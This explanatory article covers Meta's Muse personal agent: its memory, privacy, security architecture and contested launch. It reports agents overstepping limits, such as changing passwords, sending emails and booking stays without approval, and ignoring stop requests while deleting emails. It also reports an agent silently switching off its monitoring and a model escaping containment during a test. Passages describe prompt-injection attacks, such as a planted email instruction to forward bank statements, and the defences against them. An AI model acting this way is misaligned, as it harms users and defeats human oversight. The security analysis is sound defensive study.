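A suggestion like this is harder to get right than a scheduled search, because the model has to decide whether to interrupt. It might message someone about a double booking but not about a slightly cheaper phone contract. If it writes too often, people will mute the thread and may miss the message about the double booking, but an agent that seldom writes is little more useful than a chatbot with access to their calendar.

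Meta also plans to put Muse in its AI glasses. On 23 September, Zuckerberg presented a device called the Muse Charm at Meta Connect, according to The Week's *Muse* (2026).

### Other companies' agents in WhatsApp

When Muse was still called Hatch, futureproof.work's enthusiastic article *Meta unveils Hatch* described an upcoming WhatsApp feature that would connect users with other companies' AI agents. It also speculatively described a marketplace growing around the feature, with Hatch at the center. A user might then keep one thread with Muse and another with an airline's agent, or replace Muse with a competitor.

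Programmers had already shown some interest in reaching an agent this way, since OpenClaw began on WhatsApp. Meta's interest is less clear because it would be giving Muse's rivals access to its customers. However, those customers would stay in an app that Meta owns, and Meta could set conditions for the rivals.

There is little evidence that anything came of the plan. In its announcement of Muse, Meta offers WhatsApp as a place to talk to Muse and doesn't mention outside agents. It is unclear whether Meta has dropped the feature, postponed it or released it quietly. The Personal Agent Protocol does not replace the feature, because a user still needs some other way to reach the agent.

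### What Muse remembers and how it forgets

A language model does not retain anything between conversations, so the software around it has to save notes and supply the relevant ones with later messages. Suppose a user mentions in September that a friend called Priya can't eat nuts, and the agent saves a note about it. When the user plans a dinner in November, the software finds that note and the model suggests a menu without nuts. Meta gives a similar example, in which Muse remembers friends' dietary restrictions before sending the invitations.

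ClawBeat's *Meta’s New Muse AI Agent May Be the Creepiest Ever Released* (2026) reports that Futurism described Muse as having a "curated long-term memory". The word "curated" suggests that Muse keeps selected notes rather than a full transcript. eesel reports that Muse's memory is stored on the user's virtual machine in Meta's cloud, and that data leaves this machine only for the model to process and for telemetry (technical reports on how the system is running).

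Muse learns from conversations and from the apps people connect. According to Social Media Today, it also draws context from the user's Facebook and Instagram profiles, which is presumably how it finds saved recipes. Other saved posts can be more revealing. Someone who saves ten videos about getting a baby to sleep probably has a baby, which they may not have told their employer. An agent that also handles their work email would have access to both the saved videos and the email.

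Muse can also infer things that nobody has told it. In early testing, it worked out where a user's family lived from an Amazon shipping address, according to Tech Times UK's *Meta's Muse AI Assistant Uncovers a User's Family Location* (2026). A person could have done the same, but few would have bothered to search through old orders for the address, whereas an agent can read years of them in minutes.

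Users can tell Muse to "forget" something in its memory. Asking it to forget about Priya's nuts would probably delete the note. But if the fact came from an email that Muse can still read, the agent could learn it again the next time it searches the mailbox. To prevent this, the user would also have to delete the email or disconnect the account. Deleting a note can't undo training that has already used the conversation. People who don't want Meta to train its models on what they tell Muse have to opt out, and it makes sense to do so at the start.

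Priya has no such controls. She may never have used Muse, and she can't ask someone else's agent what information it has about her. Krištopaitytė (2026) made this point about friends, family and contacts in *Meta Muse AI agent raises privacy fears for non-users*, and warned that 3.9 billion Meta users could feed Muse's memory. That figure overstates the present problem because it counts Meta's users, not Muse's, but the basic objection doesn't depend on it. Most people's phones already hold their friends' addresses and birthdays, but an address book doesn't combine them with ten years of email and draw conclusions.

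### What reviewers found

Muse got a warmer reception than Meta's earlier AI products, such as the video generator Vibes, according to The News International's *Meta’s Muse AI took over real life tasks, here’s where it failed* (2026). The technology writer M.G. Siegler had mocked Meta for months, but in *Meta's Amusing Muse* (2026) he called the agent "pretty great" and perhaps the first Meta product he had really liked using since Paper, an old Facebook app. He was writing eight days after the launch, however, and wondered whether Meta could keep people using it.

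Radochia's review for Android Authority covers a week with Muse. He collects old electronics, such as Palm organizers and Apple PowerBooks, and told Muse to scan eBay for deals twice a day. The first list included some items in bad condition and others that weren't quite what he wanted. He then asked for items that were new in the box or in excellent condition, sorted by newest listing and available to buy immediately. After that, he says, it "worked perfectly" and saved him about half an hour of searching in the evening.

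He is a good judge of the items on the list, but he couldn't tell whether Muse had missed any bargains. His email test is better evidence because he had something to compare it with. He receives many messages a day from public relations agencies and asked Muse to pick out those offering products for review. It found an important one that he had missed. It also tracks whether he has replied and what the agencies write back.

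A Hacker News user quoted by eesel reported another success. The user asked Muse to deal with a booking that the airline SAS had mishandled. Muse searched all the emails from SAS and found the ones confirming that the airline had already reimbursed the food costs. The user would not have found time to do this otherwise.

These errands were mainly searching and sorting, where a mistake does little harm. Radochia was still unsure how comfortable he was with AI buying things for him. The Verge's reviewer set out to test the assistant on a wider range of tasks. Shopping, email and trip planning mostly worked, according to the summary in AInauten's *Meta’s Muse AI works and creeps me out*. The reviewer was uneasy because Muse had gathered far more personal information on its own than expected.

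Muse could find Radochia's missed offer only because it could read all his email, and the same access would let it find a medical bill or a letter from a lawyer. AInauten sensibly advises people who want to share as little data as possible to check the permissions first, but permissions can be hard to understand. A writer for Inc. magazine found that Muse had accessed the contents of private text messages, apparently by reading their notifications.

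The headline of TechRadar's *I gave Muse access to my personal data* predicts that personal agents will probably change the world. But another TechRadar article, *Meta Muse read a writer's private messages without permission*, says its writer is not ready to hand their life over to an agent because of the incident with the text messages.

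## How the agent's computer, passwords and actions are guarded

An agent that reads its user's email also reads what strangers send, and Meta assumes that some of them will try to take control of it. Tarek Sheasha, a software engineer and vice president at Meta Superintelligence Labs, the company's AI unit, writes in *How We Built Safety Into Muse* (2026) that any agent of this kind will make mistakes and that attackers will sometimes reach it through the data it reads. Staff at the unit had been using the agent since early 2026, and giving it their own inboxes and calendars "didn't always work out as planned".

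Meta trained the model to be wary of prompt injections but doesn't rely on it to catch them all. Most of the design limits what a deceived agent can do. Engineers at Microsoft, writing about agents in general, have argued that controls have to be somewhere the agent can't reach. An agent may not follow an instruction forbidding it to leak passwords, and it may find a way around a control inside its own environment.

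### One computer, divided in two

Every user gets their own virtual machine, called Muse Secure VM, in Meta's cloud. It holds the agent, the user's files, and the passwords and access tokens for connected services. Meta says no other user's agent can reach it, so an attacker who takes over one person's agent should not be able to read another person's email. Koebler reported in *Meta Rushed to Fix Muse ‘VM Escape' Vulnerability Immediately Before Launch* (2026) that Meta rushed to fix a flaw in this isolation just before the launch.

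Muse's "own computer" is a private workspace that depends on a lot of shared equipment. XenoSpectrum's *MetaのAI「Muse」は一人1台のクラウドPCで動く* (2026), an article in Japanese, reports that an independent inspection found two virtual processors, about 8 gigabytes of memory and 100 gigabytes of storage, roughly what a cheap laptop has. The article cautions that these figures are not a guaranteed specification and have no bearing on how capable the model is. The language model runs on other computers, and the browser sometimes does too. The user's files stay from one day to the next, but the same virtual machine doesn't run the whole time.

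Meta has divided the virtual machine into two parts. The agent, its tools and the user's working files are in what Sheasha calls a runtime cell, which has its own complete copy of Debian, a version of the Linux operating system. The security programs and the more sensitive data are outside the cell.

On an ordinary Linux machine, a program with "root" powers can read and change almost everything. An agent that writes and installs software may need such powers, so Meta grants them, but only within the cell. Outside it, the agent has no special rights. Meta also blocks some requests to the operating system, so the agent can't inspect the memory of other programs, where it might find a password. Nor can it reconfigure the network, which might let it send data by a route that nobody checks.

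The two parts still share the core of one operating system, as such cells generally do, so a serious flaw in that core could weaken the barrier between them. An attacker who got through would control one user's machine but would still have to break out of it to reach anyone else's.

One of the programs outside the cell, hatch-safety, which keeps the agent's old code name, uses separate models to check the main language model's inputs and outputs for prompt injections and other threats. Sheasha's account describes the system at launch, and Meta may have changed parts of it since. *Meta outlines Muse Wonder safeguards for AI agents acting on your behalf* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that in October the company outlined safeguards for agents alongside its newer Muse Wonder models.

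### Passwords the agent can use but not see

When Moxie Marlinspike tested the prototype, he found that an email could make it reveal a password. A language model can repeat anything in its input, so the surest way to stop it from leaking a password is to keep the password out of its input.

Meta says that it puts credentials in secure storage, including passwords that people type into Muse's browser, and that Muse can use them without seeing them. The Indian news outlet Mathrubhumi reports that the agent works with surrogate tokens in place of the real credentials.

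Systems of this kind generally keep passwords away from the agent. To log in to a garden center's website, for example, the agent writes a request with a placeholder where the password should go. A program outside the cell checks that the request is going to the garden center's real address, replaces the placeholder with the password and sends the request on. The reply goes back to the agent without the password. If an attacker then persuades the agent to reveal everything it has on the account, the attacker gets the placeholder, which is useless anywhere else. The single-use card from Link gives similar protection to the user's real card number.

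This protects the password, but a logged-in agent could still misuse the account, for example by placing a large order the user didn't want.

### How an email gets out

If a tenant asks Muse to tell the landlord that the boiler has broken down, the model writes the message and a command to send it to the landlord's address. Everything that leaves the virtual machine has to pass through Sentinel, a separate program that runs on the same machine but outside the cell, so the command goes there before it reaches the email service.

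Sentinel looks for a permission that covers the email. This can come from the user or the system, according to David Singleton, vice president of engineering for consumer products at Meta's AI unit. If the tenant has already allowed Muse to write to the landlord, the email goes out. If the tenant has allowed Muse only to read email, Sentinel should block it. If no existing rule covers the email, the tenant gets a prompt to approve or refuse it. After approval, software outside the cell can supply the credentials, and the email service delivers the message. The model receives a line of text confirming this and can continue the errand.

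Singleton says the prompts come directly to the user and don't pass through the model. If the model wrote them, an attacker who controlled it could show the tenant a request to email the landlord while sending the real message to a stranger. Sentinel can instead base the prompt on the message waiting to be sent. The tenant's answer presumably also bypasses the model, since otherwise the model could fake an approval.

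It is less clear how Sentinel reaches its decisions. Singleton describes a program that matches requests to rules, which an attacker can't mislead with clever wording. But Meta's launch announcement calls Sentinel an "agent", which suggests that a language model may make some of the decisions. A model would be better at handling requests that no rule anticipated, such as an unusual form on a council website, but clever wording might mislead it too.

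The app keeps a record of past and planned actions, which Meta calls a complete audit trail. The tenant can use it to look up when the email was sent and what else Muse did that day. The list of planned actions may be more useful, because the tenant can still stop an email that hasn't been sent. The list of past actions is reliable after an attack only if it comes from the software around the model, because a model under an attacker's control could leave things out.

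### A harmful instruction in the reply

The landlord answers the next day, but someone has broken into the landlord's email account and added a line to the reply telling the agent to forward the tenant's bank statements to an unfamiliar address. Muse has to read the reply to find out about the boiler, so it also reads the instruction.

The models in hatch-safety may recognize the attack as the text goes in. If they miss it, the main model may still ignore the instruction because of its training. If that fails too, the model searches the mailbox for bank statements and writes a command to send them. The tenant has never given permission for emails to this address, so Sentinel holds the message and the tenant gets a prompt to approve sending bank statements to a stranger, which most people would refuse. The attacker doesn't get the tenant's email password, because the model never had it.

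But if the tenant had grown tired of prompts and allowed Muse to email anyone about anything, Sentinel would find that this permission covered the message, and the statements would go out. Sentinel can establish that the user has allowed a certain kind of action, but that doesn't show that the user wants this particular one. Honest mistakes can get through in the same way. For example, permission to answer the landlord also covers a reply that agrees to a rent increase.

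An agent can do some harm just by giving its user false information. If it has misread the reply, or if an attacker has deceived it, it may tell the tenant that the plumber is coming on Friday when nobody is coming. Only a message to the tenant leaves the machine, so nothing prompts Sentinel to intervene. The design also offers little protection against someone who gets hold of the tenant's unlocked phone, since that person can approve requests as the tenant.

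Meta seems to expect that some attacks will succeed. It pays security researchers up to $130,000 for a prompt injection that affects one user, and up to $300,000 for the most serious problems of any kind. Sheasha says Muse's mistakes should be "much less frequent" and do much less damage because of the safety systems, but doesn't promise that they will stop.

Security Arsenal's *Meta's Muse Personal AI Agent* (2026), a security company's briefing published two days after the launch, reported no known attack on Muse and no published vulnerability. It focused more on the risk to businesses, calling agents "the fastest-growing unmanaged attack surface in the enterprise", meaning that employees may start using them at work before anyone there has decided whether they should. The warning is reasonable, though a security company stands to gain from making it. If an accountant connects a work mailbox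 to Muse, the agent can read clients' tax returns, and the firm's security staff may not know. A well-isolated virtual machine doesn't prevent this, because the accountant has given the agent that access on purpose.

### How often to ask

Asking the user to approve every action could prevent harm within existing permissions, but the user would have to read every prompt. Reading thirty a day properly, at half a minute each, would take fifteen minutes, half the time Radochia saved each evening by letting Muse search eBay. In practice people would read faster, and many would stop reading after a week or two.

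Anthropic has evidence of this from Claude Code, its agent for programmers, which used to ask for permission at each turn. Users approved roughly 93% of the prompts, and Anthropic found that the more prompts people saw, the less attention they paid to each. The approval rate alone doesn't show whether users were careless. Careful users would approve 93% of requests if that share were harmless, but users who approved by reflex could produce the same figure, and would let through nearly all the harmful requests. Programmers are better placed than most people to judge what an agent is asking for, so users of a consumer agent may do no better.

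Executives at Meta told Axios that they were aware of the problem. Muse is supposed to ask before taking more sensitive actions and to proceed with lower-risk ones that the user has already authorized. Anthropic has moved in a similar direction with an automatic mode that handles the safer approvals. Microsoft's engineers argue that the system with the most approval prompts is not the safest.

The drawback is that someone has to decide in advance which actions are low-risk. Moving a calendar entry can seem harmless, but it is a serious mistake if the entry is a court date. If the agent asks for confirmation too rarely, the user finds out about such a mistake only afterwards.

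Meta gives sending an email and making a purchase as examples of actions that need approval, but it also lets people authorize Muse to send email on their behalf. According to Singleton, an email needs approval unless the user has already given permission. A user who agrees to anything broader than the message on the screen may therefore not see every email before it goes.

Users can narrow the permissions they give Muse. Someone selling a car, for example, can give it read access to email so that it can read buyers' messages. That is enough if the seller prefers to write the replies. Otherwise, the seller can add write access limited to this sale, so that Muse can answer a question about the mileage but not write to the seller's boss. The seller can also set the permission to expire after two weeks, so that an attacker who reaches the agent in the third week can no longer use it to send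 emails. People can also change a permission or disconnect a service at any time, but they have to remember to do so once the car is sold.

A stricter option is to leave the mailbox unconnected. *How to set up a dedicated email address for your Muse* (Bell, 2026) explains how to give the agent its own address and forward it only selected messages. The car seller could forward the three serious offers and keep the rest of the ten years of email out of the agent's reach. One of the three could still contain a prompt injection, but the agent would have far less information to give away. But Muse couldn't find anything the user hadn't thought to forward, such as the important message Radochia had missed.

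### What Meta can see

All these measures protect users from outsiders and from the agent, but Meta owns the computers. SiliconANGLE's *Meta debuts its ‘secure by design’ personal AI agent Muse* (2026) described the launch as a bet that people will be more willing to use agents that are simple and trustworthy. Meta may find it harder to earn trust than to make the agent simple.

Singleton has acknowledged that Meta could technically access what is in a user's virtual machine. Company policy forbids this, but users can't check whether Meta enforces the policy, and Meta could change it. Zuckerberg promised in his August essay that no one else would be able to see what a person's agent handles. The version of Muse that Meta launched four weeks later does not guarantee that.

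Ordinary tasks also require some data to leave the virtual machine. When Muse summarizes an email, the email's text goes to the computers that run the language model. Sheasha says the data sent out for this purpose and for telemetry is limited.

The terms on training are less protective than those on access. By default, Meta may train on people's queries to its models, and its launch announcement mentions the opt-out but not where to find it. When Muse became available to adults in the European Union on 7 December, it had a separate setting for training, according to GeekRadar's *Meta’s Muse arrives in the EU with separate controls for access* (2026). Users there decide separately what Muse can read in a connected account, whether their conversations can help improve Meta's models, and whether to approve an email or a purchase, so disconnecting Gmail does not turn off training.

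The default's scope is unclear. Axios refers to "queries", Meta to "interactions" and GeekRadar to "conversations". All three terms cover a question typed to Muse, but they may or may not cover an email from the user's sister that Muse reads while answering it, although the email's text goes to the same model.

Meta makes a firmer promise to keep people's conversations and the data in their virtual machines out of its ad systems. Muse itself has no ads either, though Wang told Axios that the company was exploring ways to earn money from commerce. The Next Web's *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent that books, buys and negotiates* mentions this promise alongside the fact that Meta had built the world's largest behavioral advertising business. That is a reason to be suspicious, but it isn't evidence that Meta is breaking its promise.

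The promise also doesn't cover what shops tell Meta, which users may not realize. Many online shops report their sales to Meta to find out whether their ads are working. If Muse buys a tent from one of them, Meta's ad systems could receive a record of the purchase, and the user may then see ads for sleeping bags even if Muse has shared nothing.

### The Confidential VM

At the September launch, Meta said it would introduce a second version of the virtual machine, Muse Confidential VM, later in the year for people who don't want to depend on the company's policies. It appears not to have done so by early December.

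A cloud operator can normally read the memory of the virtual machines on its hardware. A confidential virtual machine prevents this by having the processor encrypt the memory, as sysdesign-wiki's *Confidential Virtual Machine (CVM)* explains. Meta says a person's entire virtual machine, including conversations, would be encrypted with a key that only that person holds. The key would stay on the person's device.

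But a user's phone also has to check that it is connecting to a genuine confidential machine and not to an altered one that keeps a copy of everything for Meta. The usual method is remote attestation, in which the processor signs a statement of which software it has loaded and the app on the phone compares this with the version Meta has published. The phone unlocks the data only if the two match.

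This comparison can't reveal a back door in the published version itself, so Meta plans to let selected security firms audit the source code regularly. It will also publish the finished program files and keep a public log of them, so that it can't quietly give one user a different version from everyone else. Marlinspike, who also developed Confer, an AI service designed for privacy, is working with Meta on the project.

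Encrypting the virtual machine achieves little if the text of every email is then sent to a language model on an ordinary server. Meta has dealt with this problem before, in WhatsApp's Private Processing feature, by running the model on graphics processors with similar protection. Muse would need the same arrangement for a model that processes whole mailboxes and runs overnight.

ANSSI, the French government's cybersecurity agency, is cautious about confidential computing in general. It advises users to adopt the technology only when the expected security benefits exceed the development costs, and to take the remaining risks into account. It also wants providers to let customers verify all the hardware and software that the protection depends on. The advice about costs is meant for organizations that build their own systems and hardly applies to someone who downloads Muse. The demand for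 full verification is relevant to Muse users, and Meta's planned audits and public log would meet at least some of it.

If only the user holds the key, Meta can't read the data, but it also can't recover the data if the user loses the key and has no backup. Encryption also wouldn't protect the tenant's bank statements if the agent were deceived. The agent has to be able to read them to be useful, so it could still try to send them to a stranger, and the tenant would still depend on Sentinel to stop it.

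## The safety tests and the decision to launch

Summer Yue, director of safety and alignment at Meta's AI unit, works on getting AI systems to do what people intend. In February 2026, about half a year before Meta launched Muse, she gave OpenClaw, an agent without these protections, access to her email. It got out of control and started deleting messages. According to 404 Media's *Meta Director of AI Safety*, she called this a "rookie mistake".

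Yue's post supports the accounts in which she lost emails rather than files. Gizmodo writes that the agent kept deleting emails as she pleaded with it to stop. She wrote that she couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to her Mac mini, the small desktop computer that hosted the agent, as if to defuse a bomb. The post appears in 凤凰网's *Meta发布AI智能体Muse* (2026), a detailed Chinese retelling of a New York Times investigation. If she reached the computer in time to save some of her messages, the reports that the agent deleted her entire inbox are exaggerated.

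A message telling an agent to stop is more text for the model, which may be in the middle of a long job or may not follow the instruction. Shutting down the program works whatever the model does. Muse's users can't get to the machine it runs on, which is in one of Meta's data centers, so they need a way to stop the agent that works even if the model doesn't follow instructions.

The next incident happened inside Meta in March. Mann broke the story in *Inside Meta, a Rogue AI Agent Triggers Security Alert*. According to the website Metodo Viral, an employee had posted a technical question on an internal forum, and an engineer asked an AI agent to analyze it. The agent wrote an answer and posted it on the forum itself. The website reports that the episode exposed sensitive data and that Meta classed it as "Sev 1", close to the top of its scale. The engineer had not asked the agent to post its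 answer, and nothing made it wait for permission before doing so.

Katie Paul of Reuters reported in September that major technical and security incidents at Meta had risen 40% from the year before, because of a surge in AI-written code and problems with agents. The time staff spent dealing with the incidents had risen 70%.

### How Meta tested Hatch

None of this discouraged Meta's AI leaders. Nat Friedman, who runs AI products there, had connected his own OpenClaw to his home cameras so it could remind him to drink water. He ordered 200 Mac minis and stacked them outside his office for employees to take. In February he wrote two internal memos, "The Claw is the Law" and "Trust is a Must", according to 凤凰网's *汪滔交底* (2026), an article about an interview with Alexandr Wang. A small team built a prototype in a week or two, and Friedman demonstrated it to Meta's board the same month.

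By April Meta had a version it could have released, according to Vishal Shah, its vice president of AI products. Shah told Paul that the company delayed the release that month to make the agent more secure.

Meanwhile, employees used Hatch on their own accounts, a practice software companies call "dogfooding". For an agent, this has a clear advantage over the simulated sites on which Meta trained the model, because a real inbox already contains half-finished conversations, old passwords and scams that Meta would otherwise have to invent. Testers also notice mistakes because their own money and email are involved.

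But a few thousand employees can't find every rare mistake. If an agent did something seriously wrong in one task out of 10,000, a thousand testers who each gave it five tasks a day would see one such mistake every two days, and might well dismiss it as bad luck. A million customers who used it equally often would see 500 a day. Meta's employees also know more about software than most of its customers, so they are more likely to realize that something is wrong when they see a strange request.

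Meta had some outside help from Moxie Marlinspike, who tried to attack the agent, with the success described earlier. Zuckerberg has said that the AI unit works with external evaluators in several areas, but it is unclear whether Muse was one of those areas.

In an interview translated in 虎嗅网's *Meta首席AI官Alexandr Wang披露Muse内幕* (2026), Wang recalled that the team also spent the seven months after the prototype dealing with unreliable models and a poor user experience. It listed more than a hundred things the agent should be able to do, then tested and trained the model on each. Frequent failures at ordinary errands would be a reason to postpone a launch even if the agent were safe. The Decoder reported that Zuckerberg had also admitted that the development of agents "hasn't really accelerated in the way that we expected", but he was talking about a reorganization of the company, so the remark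 is only indirect evidence about Muse.

### What went wrong before the launch

In early September, a few days before the launch, The Information described several failures. Drecksler (2026) summarized them for Shopifreaks in *Meta’s internal testing of its unreleased Hatch AI agent*. Other reporters later added more.

| Failure | When | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Changed the password of an employee's health-tracking account without asking | Staff tests | Drecksler; also 凤凰网, which does not name the account |
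| Sent an email that the tester had told it to clear first | Staff tests | Drecksler |
| Moved a tester's Chase travel points into a Hyatt account instead of booking a hotel | Staff tests | Drecksler |
| Steered a tester to a scam site | Staff tests | Drecksler; similar cases in 凤凰网 |
| Revealed a password in reply to an email from Marlinspike | Outside test | Drecksler |
| Ran on virtual machines with flaws that could have let an attacker out | Last weeks before launch | Koebler |
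| Got around its guardrails and exposed a person's iCloud photos | Reported by launch week | Paul |
| Stopped watching for items that sell out quickly, sometimes by switching the monitoring off | Reported by launch week | Paul |

Some of these may have started as reasonable plans. People who want to pay for a Hyatt room with Chase points normally have to move the points to Hyatt first, and the agent may have stopped after that step. Banks rarely reverse such transfers, so the tester should have had the chance to refuse. The agent could also have changed the password to complete an errand. An agent that can't log in to a website may click "forgot password", open the reset link in the mailbox it can read and choose a new password, which locks the owner out of the account.

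According to The Information's source, all the failures described in the article happened before Meta added the approval prompts. The prompts should prevent a repeat of the unapproved email. They would help less with the scam site, because a user who believes the agent's recommendation will probably approve the purchase too.

That explanation is harder to apply to the iCloud photos. Employees were still reporting problems in the week of the launch, according to internal posts that Paul saw. In the iCloud case, someone asked the agent to identify the toys in pictures from a child's birthday party, and it exposed the person's private photos. Meta did not respond to Paul's questions about specific incidents.

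The failed monitoring is more a matter of reliability than of safety. The employee had asked Muse to watch for tickets and other things that sell out fast. It stopped refreshing the page after about 15 minutes and ignored other errors without mentioning them. Someone who thinks an agent is watching for concert tickets won't check for them, so if it stops without telling them, they are worse off than with no agent. Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, complained that he kept having to log in again, sometimes several times within a few minutes. Other testers were delighted. One wrote that Muse had become "the third participant" on a three-week honeymoon in Indonesia because it had been so useful.

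Muse read a user's private text messages and gave a user's home address to a seller on Facebook Marketplace. These two well-known failures don't belong in the table because the body of 凤凰网's article describes them as problems that arose after the launch, although the summary at the top places both in the tests. Reuters' *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (2026) reported further problems in November.

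The flaws in the virtual machines were potentially the worst of the problems, because they could have affected more than one person at a time. At least one would have let an ordinary Muse user reach sensitive databases inside Meta, according to internal documents and a Meta employee who spoke to Koebler. Several were in the Linux software that runs the virtual machines, and one was related to a weakness that had become public in July. The matter reached Zuckerberg, and security teams worked nights and weekends on it.

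Koebler's source complained of "half-baked protections being rushed out to enable the launch" and said many senior engineers considered a massive data breach inevitable. This is one anonymous employee's view, and Koebler notes that hurried security work is not unusual before a big launch. But three Meta executives confirmed the hurry in a post. They wrote that a "sudden spike" in reported escapes and a greater awareness of the risks of agents had prompted the work, which began on 27 August and lasted a "handful of weeks and weekends". Muse came out less than two weeks after the work began, so unless the executives were using "handful of weeks" very loosely, some of it continued after the public had started using the agent.

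### The August meeting

The New York Times reported on 9 October that Zuckerberg had called in Wang and Friedman in August to discuss Instinct, a startup with 14 employees whose AI agent was rapidly gaining users. Meta had been holding back its own agent because of safety concerns. According to three people with knowledge of the meeting, Zuckerberg feared losing Meta's competitive advantage and said that Meta could release Muse despite the risks.

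Two of the three added that Wang and Friedman knew about safety problems in recent tests, including the changed password. Loupia (2026), in *Meta a-t-elle précipité le lancement de Muse pour devancer un concurrent ?*, says Zuckerberg "ordered" the launch, which is stronger than saying that the product could go out. The difference could matter because an order might mean that he overruled his deputies rather than agreed with them that the remaining risk was acceptable. It is unclear what Wang and Friedman recommended.

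Meta, with 3.5 billion users, worried about Instinct, a company with a very small staff, because Zuckerberg had already watched OpenAI and Anthropic get ahead of him with chatbots and programming tools. Agents may also be harder to replace than chatbots. After a month, an agent has permissions for its user's accounts and many notes about the user's family, and few people will want to set that up again with a competitor. In September, Instinct raised $1 billion at a valuation of $10 billion. Its 23-year-old founder, Noah Shinn, called the competition possibly the most exciting software race in history.

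Meta did get ahead of another large rival, OpenAI, which announced its own agents, Dots, three weeks after Muse came out. Avi Greengart, an analyst at the research firm Techsponential, thought the most interesting thing about Muse was that Meta had released it first.

A Meta spokesperson denied that pressure from Instinct had led to the launch. According to Jornal 24 Horas' *Zuckerberg ignorou riscos de segurança para acelerar lançamento do Muse, diz jornal* (2026), the spokesperson said Instinct had not changed the plans for Muse. The spokesperson also said Meta was proud of the work and had delayed the product for months to get it right.

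August was an awkward month for the decision. On 5 August Meta disclosed that Muse Spark 1.1, an earlier version of the model behind the agent, had reached the public internet during a test of its hacking abilities and broken into another organization's systems. Two days later US Senator Lisa Blunt Rochester (2026) wrote to Zuckerberg to ask about the company's safeguards, including who could authorize weaker ones during tests. The incident involved a model under evaluation and not the consumer agent, with its virtual machine and approval prompts, but it showed that Meta could misjudge how well it had contained a model.

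### Zuckerberg's case against a coordinated slowdown

Zuckerberg had given his own account on 15 September, a week after the launch and more than three weeks before the Times article, during a dispute over whether AI companies should slow down together. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wanted the leading companies to coordinate so that safety work could keep up with more capable models, and proposed a narrow exemption from competition law to let them do so. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the general approach. Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia took a position closer to Zuckerberg's.

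In his post, quoted in Business Times' *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse for Months* (2026), Zuckerberg argued that companies already have good reasons to be careful. He wrote that people won't want agents that act against their wishes, so "any lab that doesn't focus on alignment will fall behind", and that companies are liable if their models cause harm. His example was Muse, which Meta had delayed for several months to work on safety and security. He said Meta hadn't called for everyone else to do this before it would.

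He favored outside testing and wanted more evaluators to choose from. According to Kanchwala's *'Trust & Alignment Are Quickly Becoming The Most Important Capabilities'*, he also argued that Meta uses most of its computing capacity to serve people and puts less into having AI improve itself, an approach he considers one of the safer ways to develop the technology.

The argument about customers is strongest for failures that customers can see. Yue knew at once that her emails were disappearing, and anyone in her position would hesitate to use the same agent again. A person whose agent has passed an address to a stranger may never find out, and so keep recommending it to friends. Liability also misses some failures, since few people would sue over the travel points for a hotel booking.

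The delay is also a weaker example than it looks, because Amodei was talking about developing more capable models, whereas Meta had postponed releasing a product. On 2 September, six days before Muse came out, Wang told Axios that Meta had "not yet had to pause" any work for safety reasons, although it had invested more in safety. Wang and Zuckerberg can both be right, since a company can delay an agent while training its next model at full speed, but in that case Muse is not an example of the slowdown Amodei wanted.

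If the Times is right about Instinct, the example may even support people who favor coordination, who worry that each company will cut short its safety work when a competitor gets ahead. Forlini (2026) makes a related point about Meta in *Meta’s Muse models reach the AI frontier*. A joint slowdown is only as effective as the company that slows down least, and Zuckerberg rejected the idea again in October. Still, an agreement among the largest laboratories might not have covered a company of 14 people, so it is doubtful that one would have relieved the pressure on Meta in August.

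Zuckerberg also sees a danger in waiting. In an interview during launch week, he said he worried more about a few companies controlling AI than about wide access to it, and called it "quite dangerous" for labs to hold back advanced models, according to The Next Web's *Zuckerberg tells Sources labs holding back AI models is ‘quite dangerous’*. Someone who believes this will accept more risk in a launch than someone who thinks a delay does the public no harm.

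### Whether both accounts can be true

Zuckerberg's post and the Times article can mostly both be true, because the post is about why Meta waited and the article is about why it stopped waiting. Meta could have held Muse back in April because it was unsafe and released it in September because Instinct was growing. The Times also reported that the delay was for safety, but Meta disputes that Instinct had anything to do with the timing.

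The dates partly support Meta's denial. The Information had reported in early June that Meta was planning a July launch, so Muse was late by August. Instinct's growth in August can't explain a plan from June, but it could have kept Meta from postponing again. The documents in the 24 August report don't resolve this, because they may date from before or after the meeting. If a document from before the meeting set a launch for early September, Meta's denial would be much more convincing.

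The evidence that Zuckerberg rushed the launch is the account of three people who knew about the meeting, and the fact that the agent still had known problems when it came out. The three people are probably a good source for what Zuckerberg said, but his reasons are harder to establish, since he may have mentioned Instinct as one consideration among several. The known problems don't prove that he rushed either, because companies commonly release software with flaws. Shah told Paul that Muse had "hit the minimum bar" for release and that nobody could promise it would never make a mistake.

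The best evidence would be a record of that minimum bar. If Meta wrote down in the spring which tests the agent had to pass, and Muse failed them in April but passed them by 8 September, the agent was ready by the company's own standard, regardless of what Zuckerberg thought of Instinct. If Meta relaxed the requirements after the meeting, competition made the product less safe. A list of the security fixes unfinished on launch day would also help, as would any written advice from safety staff to wait. Meta has not made any of these public.

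## Failures reported after the launch

Most of what outsiders know about Muse's mistakes since September comes from a Reuters investigation by Katie Paul, published on 18 November 2026. Reuters reviewed more than two dozen internal Meta posts about unwanted actions the agent had taken since its debut. Many came from a group where employees report problems to the team building Muse. The posts are good evidence of what employees saw on their screens, but weaker evidence of what caused it.

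### What the employees reported

One employee used Muse for weather and tide information when he went fishing. In early November it added "BTW, two bank updates" and gave him balances of $2,722.58 at Capital One and $5,899.57 at Charles Schwab. He had never mentioned banking or a bank account to Muse, and he feared it was sending him someone else's balances.

Other employees received messages about a childcare request they hadn't made, career advice they hadn't sought and orders they hadn't placed. Ma (2026), in *'This seems like an extreme privacy violation.'*, also reports an unexpected question about parental control over access to a child's data. Muse also offered to message a seller about a coffee table, which an employee called "not my conversation". That case raised concern about a "possible cross-account context leak", in which material from one person's account ends up in another's.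 Many of the stray messages read like replies to questions the recipients had never asked, according to a passage of the Reuters article that Waldvogel (2026) quoted on Mastodon.

One employee complained that Muse had reminded her to answer her sister on Signal, an encrypted messaging app she did not remember letting it read. Another reported that it had booked a non-refundable Airbnb stay without permission.

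Meta spokesperson Daniel Roberts called the examples "isolated incidents". He said many of the apparent mix-ups were hallucinations, or things the model had made up, and that Meta had already dealt with them. He also said Muse could reach other apps only with people's explicit permission. Meta added that employees have different versions of Muse from the public, so some of these problems may never have reached customers.

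### Invented messages or other people's

An agent can do something unwanted because the model misreads its task or makes something up, the agent has overly broad permissions, an outsider has planted an instruction, or the ordinary software around the model fails. Each cause needs a different fix. For example, better training won't stop a server from sending answers to the wrong people.

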